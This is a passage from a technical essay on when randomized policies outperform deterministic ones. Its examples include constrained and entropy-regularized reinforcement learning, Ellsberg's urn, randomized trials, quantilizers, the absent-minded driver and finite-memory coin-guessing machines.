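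Designers may still want a deterministic policy, for example to keep a self-driving car from changing lanes at random (McMahan, 2024, *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*). Linear programming finds the best stochastic policy in polynomial time, but finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. The blog post shows why with a traveller who earns 1 each time he leaves home. Suppose his policy names one road out of each of N towns. It earns exactly 1/(1 − γᴺ) if and only if it takes him round all N towns and back. Two constraints can require exactly that reward, so checking whether any deterministic policy meets them amounts to finding a round trip that visits every town once, which is known to be a hard problem.

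For a single constraint of several common kinds, McMahan's algorithm gets as close as desired to the best deterministic reward, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem and the accuracy required. The agent keeps track of a "demand", the expected reward it still has to deliver, and divides it among the states that might come next. The algorithm rounds these demands to keep the number of possible values manageable. This approach requires extra memory. The best stochastic policy can still outperform the best deterministic one, and the difference can be as large as that between the best and worst policies.

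### Paying the agent to be random

In entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, the designer adds randomness to the goal itself. The entropy of a policy, H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a), is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. For a single decision with rewards Q(a), the agent maximizes

Σ π(a) Q(a) + τ H(π),

where the "temperature" τ sets how much entropy is worth. The solution is

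π(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(b)/τ),

with the sum over all actions b. For two actions with rewards 1 and 0 and τ = 1, the agent takes the better action 73% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.73 and its entropy 0.58, for a total of 1.31, while always taking the better action scores 1. At τ = 0.1 the probability of the better action is 99.995%, but it never reaches 100%. Giving a tiny probability p to another action adds entropy at a rate of about −ln p, which grows without limit as p shrinks, so some randomness always pays. For decisions over many steps, the maximum in Bellman's equation becomes τ ln Σ exp(·/τ), and the rest stays the same.

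Flipping a coin at the weather station raised the reward from 0 to 0.5, but randomizing here lowers it from 1 to 0.73. The agent's total score is higher only because the designer adds a bonus for entropy. Designers do this mostly to help training, so that the agent keeps trying every action and doesn't commit too early to a wrong estimate. In this example, always taking the more probable action after training brings the reward back to 1.

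A risk-seeking agent can also benefit from mixing. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) studies a risk-seeking goal based on conditional value at risk, an average over one tail of the outcomes. Because such an agent gains from more varied outcomes, its best policy may have to randomize, but in at most one state. An agent that minimizes the same quantity does not need to randomize.

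### Betting on an unknown urn

An agent may also not know the probabilities it faces. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg challenged the view that people can treat all uncertainty as probability. In his best-known example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. Many people don't care which colour they bet on, but for either colour they prefer to bet on the urn with the known ratio. No single probability of red explains this, since red and black in the unknown urn can't both have a probability below one half.

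The maximin rule can explain it. The agent considers a set of probabilities possible and values each bet by its expected payoff under the worst of them. Suppose it thinks between 30% and 70% of the balls in the unknown urn are red. A bet that pays 1 on red is then worth 0.3, and so is the same bet on black, while a bet on the known urn is worth 0.5.

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa replied that a coin makes the unknown urn just as good. If the bettor chooses red on heads and black on tails, the bet wins with probability one half whether the ball is red or black.

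Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, points out that this calculation takes the ball first and the coin second. One can also start with the coin. After heads, the agent holds a bet on red, worth 0.3. After tails it holds a bet on black, also worth 0.3. The average is 0.3, and the coin has achieved nothing. With p for the proportion of red balls, the two calculations are

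min over p of [½ p + ½ (1 − p)] = 0.5

½ min over p of p + ½ min over p of (1 − p) = 0.3.

In the first case, nature picks one p without seeing the coin. In the second case, it sees how the coin lands and picks a different p for each result, as if someone could refill the urn between the toss and the draw. Saito treats both cases as legitimate and uses a number δ between 0 and 1 to represent how far the agent believes that its coin removes the uncertainty. At δ = 0.5, Raiffa's bet is worth 0.4.

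A coin toss can't change what is in an urn, which favours Raiffa's order when somebody has already filled the urn. But his agent must also stick to the result. Someone who thinks red is slightly more likely may bet on red even when the toss comes up for the other colour. Saito adds that the hedge depends on the agent being free to choose the colour, whereas in Ellsberg's comparisons between the urns, the experimenter had already fixed it.

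An agent that can divide its stake can hedge without a coin. Betting half a unit on red and half on black pays 0.5 whichever ball is drawn, so the order of the toss and the draw doesn't matter and the agent has no toss result to regret. A coin is useful for hedging when the agent must bet the whole stake on one color.

Infra-Bayesian decision theory, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, develops the maximin idea into a theory of learning agents. An infra-Bayesian agent can hold a set of probability distributions over environments instead of just one, and it chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across that set.

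### Why experimenters randomize

Medical researchers usually choose at random which patients get a new drug. By the averaging argument, a Bayesian with one prior never strictly needs to do this. Kasy (2016), in *Why Experimenters Might Not Always Want to Randomize*, gives an example with four people who score 0, 1, 2 and 3 on some trait measured beforehand. The outcome is the trait plus the effect of treatment plus noise with variance 1, and the experimenter estimates the effect from the difference between the group averages. If she treats the two people in the middle, both groups have an average trait of 1.5, so the mean squared error is 1, all of it from noise. If she treats the top two, the group averages differ by 2 even without treatment, and the mean squared error is 5.

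A random design's error is the average over the assignments it might select, so dropping the bad ones always helps. Kasy repeats the calculation for outcomes that fall with the square of the trait:

| The experimenter draws at random from | Error if outcomes rise with the trait | Error if they fall with its square |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 assignments with someone in each group | 3.2 | 20.6 |
| The 6 with two people in each group | 2.7 | 17.3 |
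| The 4 that treat one of the bottom two and one of the top two | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| The 2 that treat either the middle pair or the outer pair | 1.0 | 5.0 |

The last two assignments tie, so a coin toss between them does no harm.

Bayesians have long been uneasy about this conclusion. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2012), in *Randomization in a Bayesian Perspective*, begin with a remark by the statistician L. J. Savage that a naive use of the theory makes randomization worthless, and that this "does not sound right; and it is not right." Kadane and Seidenfeld see randomization as a good way, but not the only way, to make results persuasive to other people. Berry and Kadane (1997), in *Optimal Bayesian Randomization*, built a model in which a Bayesian should strictly prefer to randomize. Its key feature is that several parties see different data and make different decisions.

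In *A Theory of Experimenters* (Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues, 2020), an experimenter gives weight λ to her own expected success and weight 1 − λ to the success expected by the most pessimistic member of a sceptical audience. For a given sample size, a deterministic design is best if λ is 1 or close enough to it, as Kasy says. But for any λ below 1, a randomized design is better once the sample is large enough.

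For any fixed list that gives the drug to half the patients, a sceptic can believe that the drug is equally likely to cure everyone left off the list or to fail all of them, and that every other outcome is an even chance. The drug's overall success rate is then either 3/4 or 1/4, against 1/2 without it. The experiment is useless to the sceptic because it never gives the drug to the people whose outcomes would show which rate is right. Someone who knew the right rate would achieve a success rate of 5/8 on average, while someone guessing would achieve 1/2, a loss of 1/8. Adding patients doesn't reduce this loss as long as each is different from the rest. With random assignment, about half of the people left off the list get the drug, and their outcomes show which rate is right.

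Banerjee and colleagues prove that a standard randomized trial with N patients loses at most 1/√N compared with knowing the truth, whatever the prior. A fixed list loses more than (1 − λ)ξ, where ξ measures how much any fixed list is unable to discover under the audience's worst prior. In the example ξ is 1/8, so with λ = 0.5 a fixed list loses more than 1/16, and randomization is certain to be better with more than 256 patients.

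Kasy had also considered the worst case and still found no use for randomization. The disagreement comes from the order of moves, as it did with the urn. Kasy finds the worst case separately for each assignment and then averages, which lets nature see the assignment before choosing. In the model of Banerjee and colleagues, nature chooses without seeing it. Their order fits an experimenter who needs the sceptics to approve the trial beforehand, since randomizing can satisfy all of them when no single assignment could. Kasy's order is closer to a seminar where the audience already has the assignment and looks for its gaps.

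The protection requires an actual random draw. Banerjee and colleagues warn that assigning people alphabetically or by time of day isn't enough, because a sceptic may think either is connected with the outcome.

In practice, the two sides favor similar procedures. Checking every possible assignment is impossible for a large sample, so Kasy suggests drawing many at random and keeping the best. After 500 draws, the chance of finding one in the top 1% is above 99%. Banerjee and colleagues analyse the same procedure and find that K draws keep the loss below 2√(ln K / N). With 10,000 patients and 100 draws, this bound is about 0.043, compared with 0.01 for a single draw. The protection from randomizing disappears only when the number of draws grows exponentially with the sample size, because the experimenter is then practically choosing the best assignment herself.

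### Quantilizers

The quantilizer uses randomness to limit the harm from a goal that leaves something out. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in 2015. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a machine whose goal is to make money on the stock market, with no penalty for crashing it. A maximizer takes whichever plan makes the most money, even if that plan causes a crash.

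A quantilizer starts from a base distribution b(a) over actions, such as the plans a human trader might come up with. It ranks the actions by the stated goal, keeps the top fraction q of the probability, and draws from what is left in proportion to b. Let Q(a) be the probability that it takes action a. An action outside the top fraction has Q(a) = 0. One inside has Q(a) = b(a)/q, or less if it lies on the boundary and only part of its probability counts. So Q(a) ≤ b(a)/q for every action. If c(a) is any cost that is never negative, then

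Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ b(a) c(a).

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. Nobody has to know what the cost is.

Suppose the trader has 1,000 equally likely plans, one of which would crash the market and do 1,000,000 in damage. The base distribution's expected damage is 1,000. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer picks at random from the ten most profitable plans, and its expected damage is at most 100,000. If the crash plan is among the ten, the quantilizer picks it with probability 1/10, so the expected damage equals that bound. If the crash plan is the most profitable of all, a maximizer will pick it and do the full 1,000,000 in damage.

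A deterministic pick can keep the guarantee only if the base distribution already gives that action a probability of at least q. To prove this, let the chosen action a have cost 1 and all others cost 0. The agent's cost is then 1 and the bound is b(a)/q, so the bound holds only if b(a) ≥ q. Each of the trader's plans has a base probability of only 0.001, well below q. To keep the guarantee, the agent has to randomize over at least ten plans, because it can't choose any one of them with probability above 0.1.

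If the designer knew the cost function, the averaging argument would apply again, and the machine could use the best of the ten plans. The coin is necessary because the guarantee has to cover every possible cost function at once. A pseudorandom generator with a fixed seed would also select a single plan, and the designer would have to assume that the seed was unrelated to which plans are harmful.

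The guarantee limits expected damage to a multiple of the base distribution's, so it would offer little protection if the human trader often caused crashes. Repetition also weakens it. A machine that quantilizes each of two successive steps separately can make a particular pair of actions up to 1/q² times as likely as under the base distribution, which is 10,000 times for q = 0.01. If the same decision comes up ten times, each plan's damage stays the same, and the damage adds up, the machine could use a counter instead of randomness to go through the ten plans in order. Its total damage would equal the quantilizer's expected total.

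## Agents that cannot remember where they are

The weather station needed to randomize because it had a budget and no record of the previous hour. Even without a budget, an agent that only has to maximize expected reward may gain by randomizing if it can't remember enough to tell its situations apart.

### Two states that look the same

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives an example with two states, 1a and 1b, that look identical to the agent. The right action is B in 1a and A in 1b. The right action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the wrong one gives −R and leaves the agent where it is. Suppose the agent receives its rewards only at the end, so it can't learn from them along the way.

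A memoryless policy depends only on the present observation, so a deterministic one must always take the same action here. Always taking B earns R at most once, because that step moves the agent to 1b, where B is wrong and loses R every time. Choosing by a fair coin is right half the time in either state, so the average reward is 0. Alternating between A and B is much better, because at worst the first action is wrong and every later one earns R. With γ = 0.9, the total discounted reward is at best −8R for a fixed action, 0 for the coin, at least 8R for alternation and 10R for an agent that can see the state.

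Alternation works because the last action reveals the state. After A the agent is always in 1a: either it was there already and A was wrong, or A was right and moved it there. After B it is always in 1b. From the second step on, one bit of memory is therefore as good as a full belief state. The coin-tossing agent throws that bit away, and biasing the coin doesn't make up for it. If the agent takes B with probability q, it spends a fraction q of its time in 1b, so its chance of being right is

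q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q),

which is highest at q = 1/2. A coin that favours B puts the agent more often in the state where B is wrong.

Stuart Armstrong discusses the same problem in a blog post, *In partially observable environments, stochastic policies can be optimal*. He had informally assumed that only an agent facing other agents needs a stochastic policy. When a commenter proposed alternation, another replied that it is deterministic but requires memory. Another comment described randomness as "one way to counter state when you don't have state."

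Randomness is a poor substitute for memory in this problem, where it only prevents losses and one bit of memory is enough to earn almost all the possible reward. The difference is smaller in an example from *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2015). There are n states that look alike and n actions, and each state has one right action. The right action moves the agent to a random state, and any other leaves it where it is. With n = 10, an agent that always takes the same action soon gets stuck. Choosing uniformly at random, which is the best memoryless policy, succeeds once every 10 steps on average. A counter that goes through the actions in order succeeds once every 5.5 steps on average. As with the combination lock, choosing at random takes about twice as long, but the counter needs ten memory settings.

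### How much randomness a memoryless agent needs

Montúfar and colleagues also describe a maze in which the agent senses only the walls around it. Two cells look the same, but the agent must go east in one and west in the other to reach the reward. A deterministic memoryless policy goes the same way in both and loops forever, so the agent should choose between east and west at random in these cells. Elsewhere, it mostly knows where it is and does not need to choose at random.

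They turn this into a general bound. An observation is ambiguous if more than one state can produce it. A deterministic policy uses one action for each observation. With U ambiguous observations and A available actions, some optimal memoryless policy gives positive probability to at most U(A − 1) additional actions, counted across all observations, whatever the rewards are. The maze has two ambiguous observations and four actions, so the limit is 6. Without this result, the limit would be 30, three for each of the ten observations.

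To see why, suppose we fix the action probabilities at the ambiguous observations. Every other observation identifies the state, so choosing actions there is an ordinary MDP, which has a deterministic solution. The agent therefore needs to randomize only at the ambiguous observations. Montúfar and colleagues describe this geometrically. In an MDP, the possible long-run frequencies of states and actions form a flat-sided solid with deterministic policies at its corners, and expected reward is always highest at some corner. Under partial observability, the set is curved instead, because the agent must use the same action probabilities in states that look alike. Each way of fixing the probabilities at the ambiguous observations gives a flat-sided piece of the curved set, and the best policy is at a corner of one of these pieces.

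Montúfar, Rauh and Ay report a sharper limit in *Uncertainty and Stochasticity of Optimal Policies*. If at most k states can produce an observation, the agent never needs to mix more than k actions when it sees that observation. For example, if two states look the same and the agent has fifty actions, it needs to mix at most two. These may not be the best actions in either state. If a wrong guess would be catastrophic, the agent may do better with a cautious action that it would never take if it could see the state.

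Some agents that observe nothing still gain nothing from randomness. Montúfar, Rauh and Ay show this for cases where the share of time the agent spends in each state would be the same whichever action it repeated forever. The average reward of a random policy is then a weighted average of what each action would earn if repeated, so always taking the best action does at least as well. But in the problem of Singh and colleagues, the agent's actions determine how much time it spends in each state, and always taking B keeps it in the one state where B is wrong.

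The bounds narrow the search for a policy. Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay trained five policy models of different sizes on the maze, and the one with 23 parameters did best. The two smaller models were too limited to represent a good policy, and the two larger ones, with 29 and 30 parameters, learned more slowly. The search is still hard in general. According to *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Littman proved that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard. Singh and colleagues add that there may be no single best one. An MDP always has a policy that is optimal from every state, but in one of their examples, any change to the policy that raises the value of one observation lowers the value of another.

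### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced the best-known problem of this kind. A man in a bar is planning his drive home on the highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, which is worth 0 to him. The second exit leads home, which is worth 4. If he passes both, he has to spend the night in a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

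His only deterministic plans are to exit whenever he can, which earns 0, and never to exit, which earns 1. Neither gets him home. Suppose instead that he tosses a coin at each exit and continues with probability p. He gets home if he continues once and then exits, and he ends up at the motel if he continues twice. The plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

A fair coin gives an expected payoff of 1.25. The best value is p = 2/3, which gives 4/3. At that value, the driver takes the first exit with probability 1/3, gets home with probability 2/9 and reaches the motel with probability 4/9.

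A mixed strategy wouldn't help him. If he tosses the coin in the bar, it selects one of the two deterministic plans, so he does the same thing at both exits and his expected payoff is an average of 0 and 1. With a behavioural strategy he tosses the coin at each exit, so he can continue at the first and leave at the second.

This only appears to conflict with the averaging argument, by which some fixed seed does at least as well as random draws. The seed "continue, exit" is worth 4, but the driver can't follow it because he has forgotten which of the two instructions comes next. With fresh tosses, he doesn't need to remember his place in the list.

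### Kuhn's theorem

Game theorists call a set of points in a game that a player can't tell apart an information set. For the driver, the two exits form one information set. A player has perfect recall if any two points in the same information set follow the same sequence of his own information sets and actions. Under Kuhn's theorem, which Harold Kuhn published in 1953, such a player can replace any mixed strategy with a behavioural one, or the reverse, without changing the probability of any outcome, whatever the other players do.

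Suppose a penalty taker plans two kicks at once, drawing left-left with probability 0.3, left-right with 0.2 and right-right with 0.5. He could instead draw before each kick, shooting left first with probability 0.5. After a left kick, he shoots left again with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and after a right kick he always shoots right. Each draw uses the relative probabilities of the plans that match his kicks so far.

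If he forgets the first kick, this translation fails, because his odds for the second kick must then be the same whatever the first was. Shooting left on the second kick with probability 0.3 would make him shoot right then left 15% of the time, a sequence the mixed strategy never produces. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (2021) proves that every player without perfect recall has some mixed strategy that no behavioural strategy can reproduce in all circumstances.

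Cristau and colleagues describe a game in which the difference changes a player's chance of winning. Eve plays against Adam and chooses a or b at each step, without seeing her own moves or where she is. If she plays the same letter twice running, she either reaches her target or returns to the start, but if she plays two different letters she can fall into a trap. Eve can draw a random list of the pairs aa and bb before the game. Each pair then has an even chance of success whatever Adam does, so she eventually reaches the target with probability 1. If she instead draws afresh at every step, Adam can choose his own probabilities so that the trap is as likely as the target, and her chance is at most one half. If she has to reach the target infinitely often, her chance is 1 with the list and 0 with fresh draws.

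Eve's list is a form of memory, because it coordinates moves that she can't remember making. For this reason, *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) treats behavioural strategies as the natural choice for forgetful players. Without an opponent, a mixed strategy gains nothing anyway, by the averaging argument.

The reverse translation, in which a player makes all the draws in advance, works as long as he never reaches the same information set twice. The driver reaches his twice, which Piccione and Rubinstein call absentmindedness. A single advance draw gives him the same action at both exits, but he needs some chance of acting differently at each.

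A single decision maker can gain from a behavioural strategy only if he is absentminded in this sense. Isbell proved this in 1957, and Piccione and Rubinstein give a short proof. If the agent meets each information set at most once, then with his behaviour elsewhere held fixed, his expected payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs from the actions available at that set. He can replace the random draw with the best of these actions, do the same at the next information set, and end up with a pure strategy that is at least as good. For the driver, the same p applies twice, so the payoff contains p² and can peak between the two pure strategies. Conversely, wherever there is absentmindedness, one can choose payoffs that make randomizing worthwhile. It is enough to reward only a route on which the agent acts differently on two visits to one information set, because no pure strategy can follow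 that route.

Someone who forgets which road he took but knows that this is his second junction therefore doesn't need to flip a coin. He may need to if he forgets whether he has been at this junction before, like the driver with the 35 stop signs.

### Whether the coin is an extra input

A commenter on Wei Dai's blog post *The Absent-Minded Driver* took the problem as proof that Yudkowsky was wrong to say a deterministic algorithm can always improve on a randomized one. Others have defended Yudkowsky by questioning what counts as the algorithm. Tyrrell_McAllister, commenting on cousin_it's 2011 post *Attempts to work around Goedel's theorem by using randomness*, argued that the driver has an additional input channel. The driver knows that one third of the channel's possible readings belong to some set, and he follows a deterministic rule of exiting exactly when the reading is in that set.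 On this view, the driver with the coin does better because he knows more than the driver without one.

This is formally correct, and Wei Dai also writes the solution as a deterministic function that receives a separate random string at each exit. But the string gives the driver no information about which exit he is at. As another commenter, saturn, pointed out, the driver wants the same algorithm to give different outputs at the two exits. That is impossible if its inputs are identical, and the separate random strings make the inputs likely to differ. A random number that he draws in the bar and keeps in his pocket would not help, because it would be the same at both exits. If he could read the exit numbers on the road signs, he could get a payoff of 4, although those numbers are not random.

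Calling the coin an input therefore doesn't make it unnecessary. A driver with neither a coin nor any other varying input can't earn more than 1. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) remark in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their reply to critics, that it is "not at all obvious" that a decision maker has random devices available. Their original paper forbids external memory aids. If the driver could slide a bead across the dashboard when he passed an exit, he would always get home and earn three times what he earns on average with the best coin.

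Piccione and Rubinstein mention Isbell's older interpretation, in which the decision maker is an organization and a different employee acts at each point. If head office has to send the same instructions to both exits and the employees can't communicate, it helps if each employee flips a private coin. The coins would be unnecessary if head office could send each exit different instructions.

### Which coin to toss at the exit

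Most of the literature on the driver is about a different puzzle, which affects how he should bias his coin. In the bar, he decides to continue with probability 2/3. Since he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, he should believe on arriving at an exit that it is the first with probability 3/5. Suppose he now picks a new p for this exit and any later one. His expected payoff is

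(3/5)(4p − 3p²) + (2/5)(4 − 3p),

which is highest at p = 1/3. He would like to change his plan, although he has learned nothing that he didn't expect. The only plan that survives this kind of review is p = 4/9, and it is worth about 1.19 from the bar, less than 4/3.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in a paper also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argue that there is no inconsistency, because the driver controls only his action at the exit where he is and must take his behaviour at the other as given. If he keeps p = 2/3 there, exiting now is worth (2/5) × 4 = 8/5. Continuing is worth (3/5) × 2 + (2/5) × 1, which is also 8/5, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. By Piccione and Rubinstein's count, most of the replies to their paper reached the same probability by different arguments.

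Even on this view, no deterministic plan is stable. A driver whose rule is to exit can infer that he is at the first exit, where he should continue. A driver whose rule is to continue is equally likely to be at either exit, so he would get 2 on average by exiting, instead of 1 by continuing.

Under some theories of belief, a driver who decides to toss a coin may still want to change his decision. In *Absentmindedness and persistent instability*, Schwarz sets the value of home at 1 and everything else at 0. Judged from the bar, the best plan is then to toss a fair coin, with an expected payoff of 1/4. He then uses a different rule for beliefs, under which a driver who has decided to toss a fair coin thinks he is at the first exit with probability 3/4. By Schwarz's calculation, this driver now expects 1/2 from continuing without a toss, so he would rather not toss the coin. But if he decides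 to continue for certain, he would rather do something else.

These disagreements concern a driver who reconsiders his plan on the road. Piccione and Rubinstein think he should stick to the plan that was best when he was at the bar. If he could program his car before leaving but the car couldn't count exits, he should have it take each exit it reaches with probability 1/3.

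## Random state changes in an agent with limited memory

The absent-minded driver tosses a coin to decide what to do, but an agent can also toss one to decide what to remember. This can help an agent with very little memory, even when its actions have no effect on the world. *Learning with Finite Memory* (Hellman and Cover, 1970) works out the standard example.

### Which coin is it?

Someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it forever. One coin lands heads 60% of the time and the other 40%. After every toss, a machine guesses which coin it is. If the machine could count heads without limit, it would soon be right almost always, but it has only m internal states. A fixed rule, which may include a random draw, determines its next state from its present state and the latest toss. Its guess depends only on its state. The error is the long-run share of wrong guesses.

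With three states, a natural design is a counter. Heads moves the machine up one state and tails moves it down one, unless it is already at that end. It guesses the 60% coin at the top and the 40% coin at the bottom. The middle state is equally common with both coins, so any guess there is right half the time. With the 60% coin, the machine spends 47% of its time at the top, 32% in the middle and 21% at the bottom. Its error is the time at the bottom plus half the time in the middle, or 0.368.

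Hellman and Cover reduce the share of time spent in the middle by making the machine slow to leave the ends. At the top, tails moves it down only with a small probability δ, and at the bottom, heads moves it up only with probability δ. With the 60% coin, the machine goes from the middle to the top 1.5 times as often as to the bottom, and each stay at the top lasts 1.5 times as long on average. It therefore spends 2.25 times as long at the top as at the bottom, whatever δ is. As δ shrinks, the share of time in the middle approaches zero, and the error approaches 1/(1 + 2.25) = 0.308. With δ = 0.1 the error is 0.316, and with δ = 0.01 it is 0.309.

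The machine can't reach an error of exactly 0.308. If δ is zero, it stays forever at whichever end the first toss sends it to, and its error is 0.4. If δ is small, the machine takes a long time to recover from an unlucky start. With δ = 0.01, an average stay at one end lasts between 170 and 250 tosses.

### The best possible error

No machine with three states can get below 0.308. To state the general limit, take each possible observation and divide its probability under the first coin by its probability under the second. Let γ be the highest of these ratios divided by the lowest. Here heads has a ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and tails a ratio of 0.4/0.6 = 0.667, so γ = 2.25. The lowest error that a machine with m states can approach is

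1 / (1 + γ^((m−1)/2)).

To prove this, let λ for each state be the share of time the machine spends there with the 60% coin, divided by the share with the 40% coin. We number the states from the lowest λ to the highest and draw a line between states i and i + 1. In the long run, the machine crosses the line upwards as often as downwards with either coin.

Every upward crossing starts in a state with a ratio of at most λ(i), and the toss causing it has a ratio of at most 1.5. Upward crossings are therefore at most 1.5 λ(i) times as frequent with the 60% coin as with the 40% coin. By the same reasoning, downward crossings are at least 0.667 λ(i + 1) times as frequent. The machine crosses upward and downward equally often, so 0.667 λ(i + 1) is at most 1.5 λ(i), which means λ(i + 1) is at most γ λ(i). The machine's own random draws don't affect this comparison because their probabilities are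 the same for both coins.

There are m − 1 such steps, so the highest λ is at most γ^(m−1) times the lowest. Now let α be the error with the 60% coin and β the error with the 40% coin. Adding up the time in the states where the machine guesses each coin gives α ≥ λ(1)(1 − β) and 1 − α ≤ λ(m)β, and therefore

(1 − α)/α × (1 − β)/β ≤ γ^(m−1).

The average of α and β is lowest when they are equal. The odds of a correct guess are then at most γ^((m−1)/2), which gives the formula. The proof assumes the machine can get from any state to any other. A machine that can get stuck does no better than the limit for a machine with one fewer state, which is why the error was 0.4 at δ = 0.

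The formula also assumes that the two coins are equally likely at the start. If one is more than γ^(m−1) times as likely as the other (about five times for three states), the machine can do no better than to ignore the tosses and always guess that coin.

| Internal states | Limit with random state changes | Plain counter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.308 | 0.368 |
| 4 | 0.229 | 0.308 |
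| 6 | 0.116 | 0.229 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.116 |

For these coins, a deterministic counter with 2m − 2 states matches the limit for m states with random transitions. When m is 3, the counter needs four states. Three states and four states both take two bits to store, so randomness saves no memory in this case.

Hellman (1972), in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*, proves a similar result for every problem of this kind. For each problem there is a fixed number of bits b such that, for any memory size, the best deterministic machine with b extra bits makes fewer errors than the best randomized machine. Hellman notes that his deterministic machines don't set aside any memory to generate pseudorandom numbers, and that setting memory aside for this seems far from optimal.

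### Why fixing the seed doesn't work

*Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2023) explains why the averaging argument, that some fixed seed does at least as well as random draws, holds for the machine's guesses but not for its state changes. A fixed seed would give the machine a list of instructions, one for each toss, but like the absent-minded driver it couldn't tell which one came next. A clock would solve this, but counting a million tosses takes 20 bits of memory, and the machine in the example has fewer than two.

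A machine doesn't need random state changes if it has a clock that takes up none of its memory. In 1969 Thomas Cover designed such a machine that needs only four states to bring its long-run error down to zero. It divides the tosses into blocks and looks alternately for a block of all heads and a block of all tails. After finding a block of all heads, it guesses the 60% coin until it finds a block of all tails, when it switches its guess to the other coin. The four states hold two bits, one for the current guess and one for whether every toss so far in the block has matched the side it is looking for.

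The blocks slowly get longer, so that the 60% coin has a probability of about 1/i of filling the i-th heads block. These probabilities add up to infinity, so it fills infinitely many heads blocks. For the 40% coin, the probability is about 1/i^1.8, which has a finite sum, so it fills only finitely many. The same holds for tails with the coins reversed, and the machine eventually settles on the right guess. Koplowitz later reduced the number of states to three. Berg and colleagues leave such machines out of most of their survey because the clock is a form of memory, and an endless series of tosses requires an unlimited amount of it.

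### Where the coin saves the most

Hellman and Cover proved in 1971 that a machine with two states and random transitions can beat deterministic machines with any given number of states. Suppose a machine must guess which of two coins is being tossed, where coin A lands tails once in a million tosses and coin B once in a hundred. A two-state machine can guess B whenever it sees tails and, after each heads, go back to guessing A with probability 1/10,000. If the coin is A, the machine nearly always goes back to guessing A before the next tails, while if the coin is B, the next tails nearly always comes before the machine switches back. The machine is right about 99% of the time with either coin.

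A deterministic machine that counts the heads since the last tails and switches to A at 460 would be about as accurate, but it would need 461 states. If tails became a hundred times rarer with both coins, two random states would still be enough, with a return probability of one in a million, while the counter would need about 46,000 states. If tails are rare enough, a deterministic machine of any given size will almost always have no record of the last one.

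This doesn't conflict with Hellman's result. He shows that, for a given problem, the number of extra bits an agent needs to work without randomness doesn't grow with the size of its memory. But no single number is enough for all problems. Measuring in bits also makes the extra memory look smaller, since 46,000 states take only 16 bits.

Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, in *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules*, attribute the gap between random and deterministic machines to rare moves. A random machine can make a move with arbitrarily small probability, but a deterministic machine moves only in response to a toss, so each possible move from its present state is at least as probable as the rarer side of the coin. Let a = log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of the first coin's rarer side, and let b be the same quantity for the second coin. In a large deterministic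 machine, each additional state divides the error by at most about 2^(ab/(a+b)).

For coins that land heads 99% and 40% of the time, a is 6.64 and b is 1.32, so each state divides the error by a factor of at most 2.1 if state changes are deterministic. With random state changes, the factor is √γ, which is about 12. As the first coin's chance of heads approaches 100%, the deterministic factor never exceeds 2.5, while the random one grows without limit. For coins that land heads 60% and 40% of the time, the deterministic bound is looser than Hellman and Cover's limit, so it adds no further restriction.

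The same paper describes a deterministic machine that comes close to the bound in extreme cases. It waits for a long run of heads or a long run of tails, whichever comes first, and then never changes its guess. For the 99% and 40% coins, a machine with ten states can wait for seven heads or two tails in a row, and it is wrong about one time in 400. The limit for ten states with random changes is about one error in six billion.

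The random machine needs a source of randomness. It could extract random bits from the tosses, because heads-tails and tails-heads are equally likely in any pair. But Berg and colleagues point out that it would have to store those bits, which could take a lot of memory. A draw with a probability of one in 10,000 needs more than a dozen fair bits. The two-state machine is therefore practical only if its randomness comes from outside, such as from a physical device.

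Randomness doesn't help this much in every problem. The survey by Berg and colleagues reports that when the task is to estimate a coin's bias, instead of choosing between two known coins, the squared error of deterministic and random machines shrinks at the same rate as a function of memory.

### The mayor's umbrella

*Randomization and Simplification*, the working paper behind Kalai and Solan's 2003 article, gives an example of an agent that acts, unlike the coin-guessing machine, which only forms beliefs. In a town where the weather repeats the pattern rain, rain, sun, the mayor decides each morning whether to take an umbrella. He scores 1 if the choice suits the weather and 0 if it doesn't. He has two internal states, A and B. He takes the umbrella in A and leaves it at home in B, and he can change state after seeing the day's weather.

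The best deterministic rule is to take the umbrella every day, which is right two days in three. Changing to B after rain would make him wrong on the second rainy day, and staying in A makes him wrong on the sunny one. Suppose instead that he always returns to A after sun, moves from A to B with probability p after rain, and stays in B if it rains again. He is right on the first rainy day for certain, on the second with probability 1 − p, and on the sunny day unless he has stayed in A both times. His average score is

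[1 + (1 − p) + 1 − (1 − p)²] / 3 = (2 + p − p²) / 3,

which is highest at p = 1/2, where it is 3/4.

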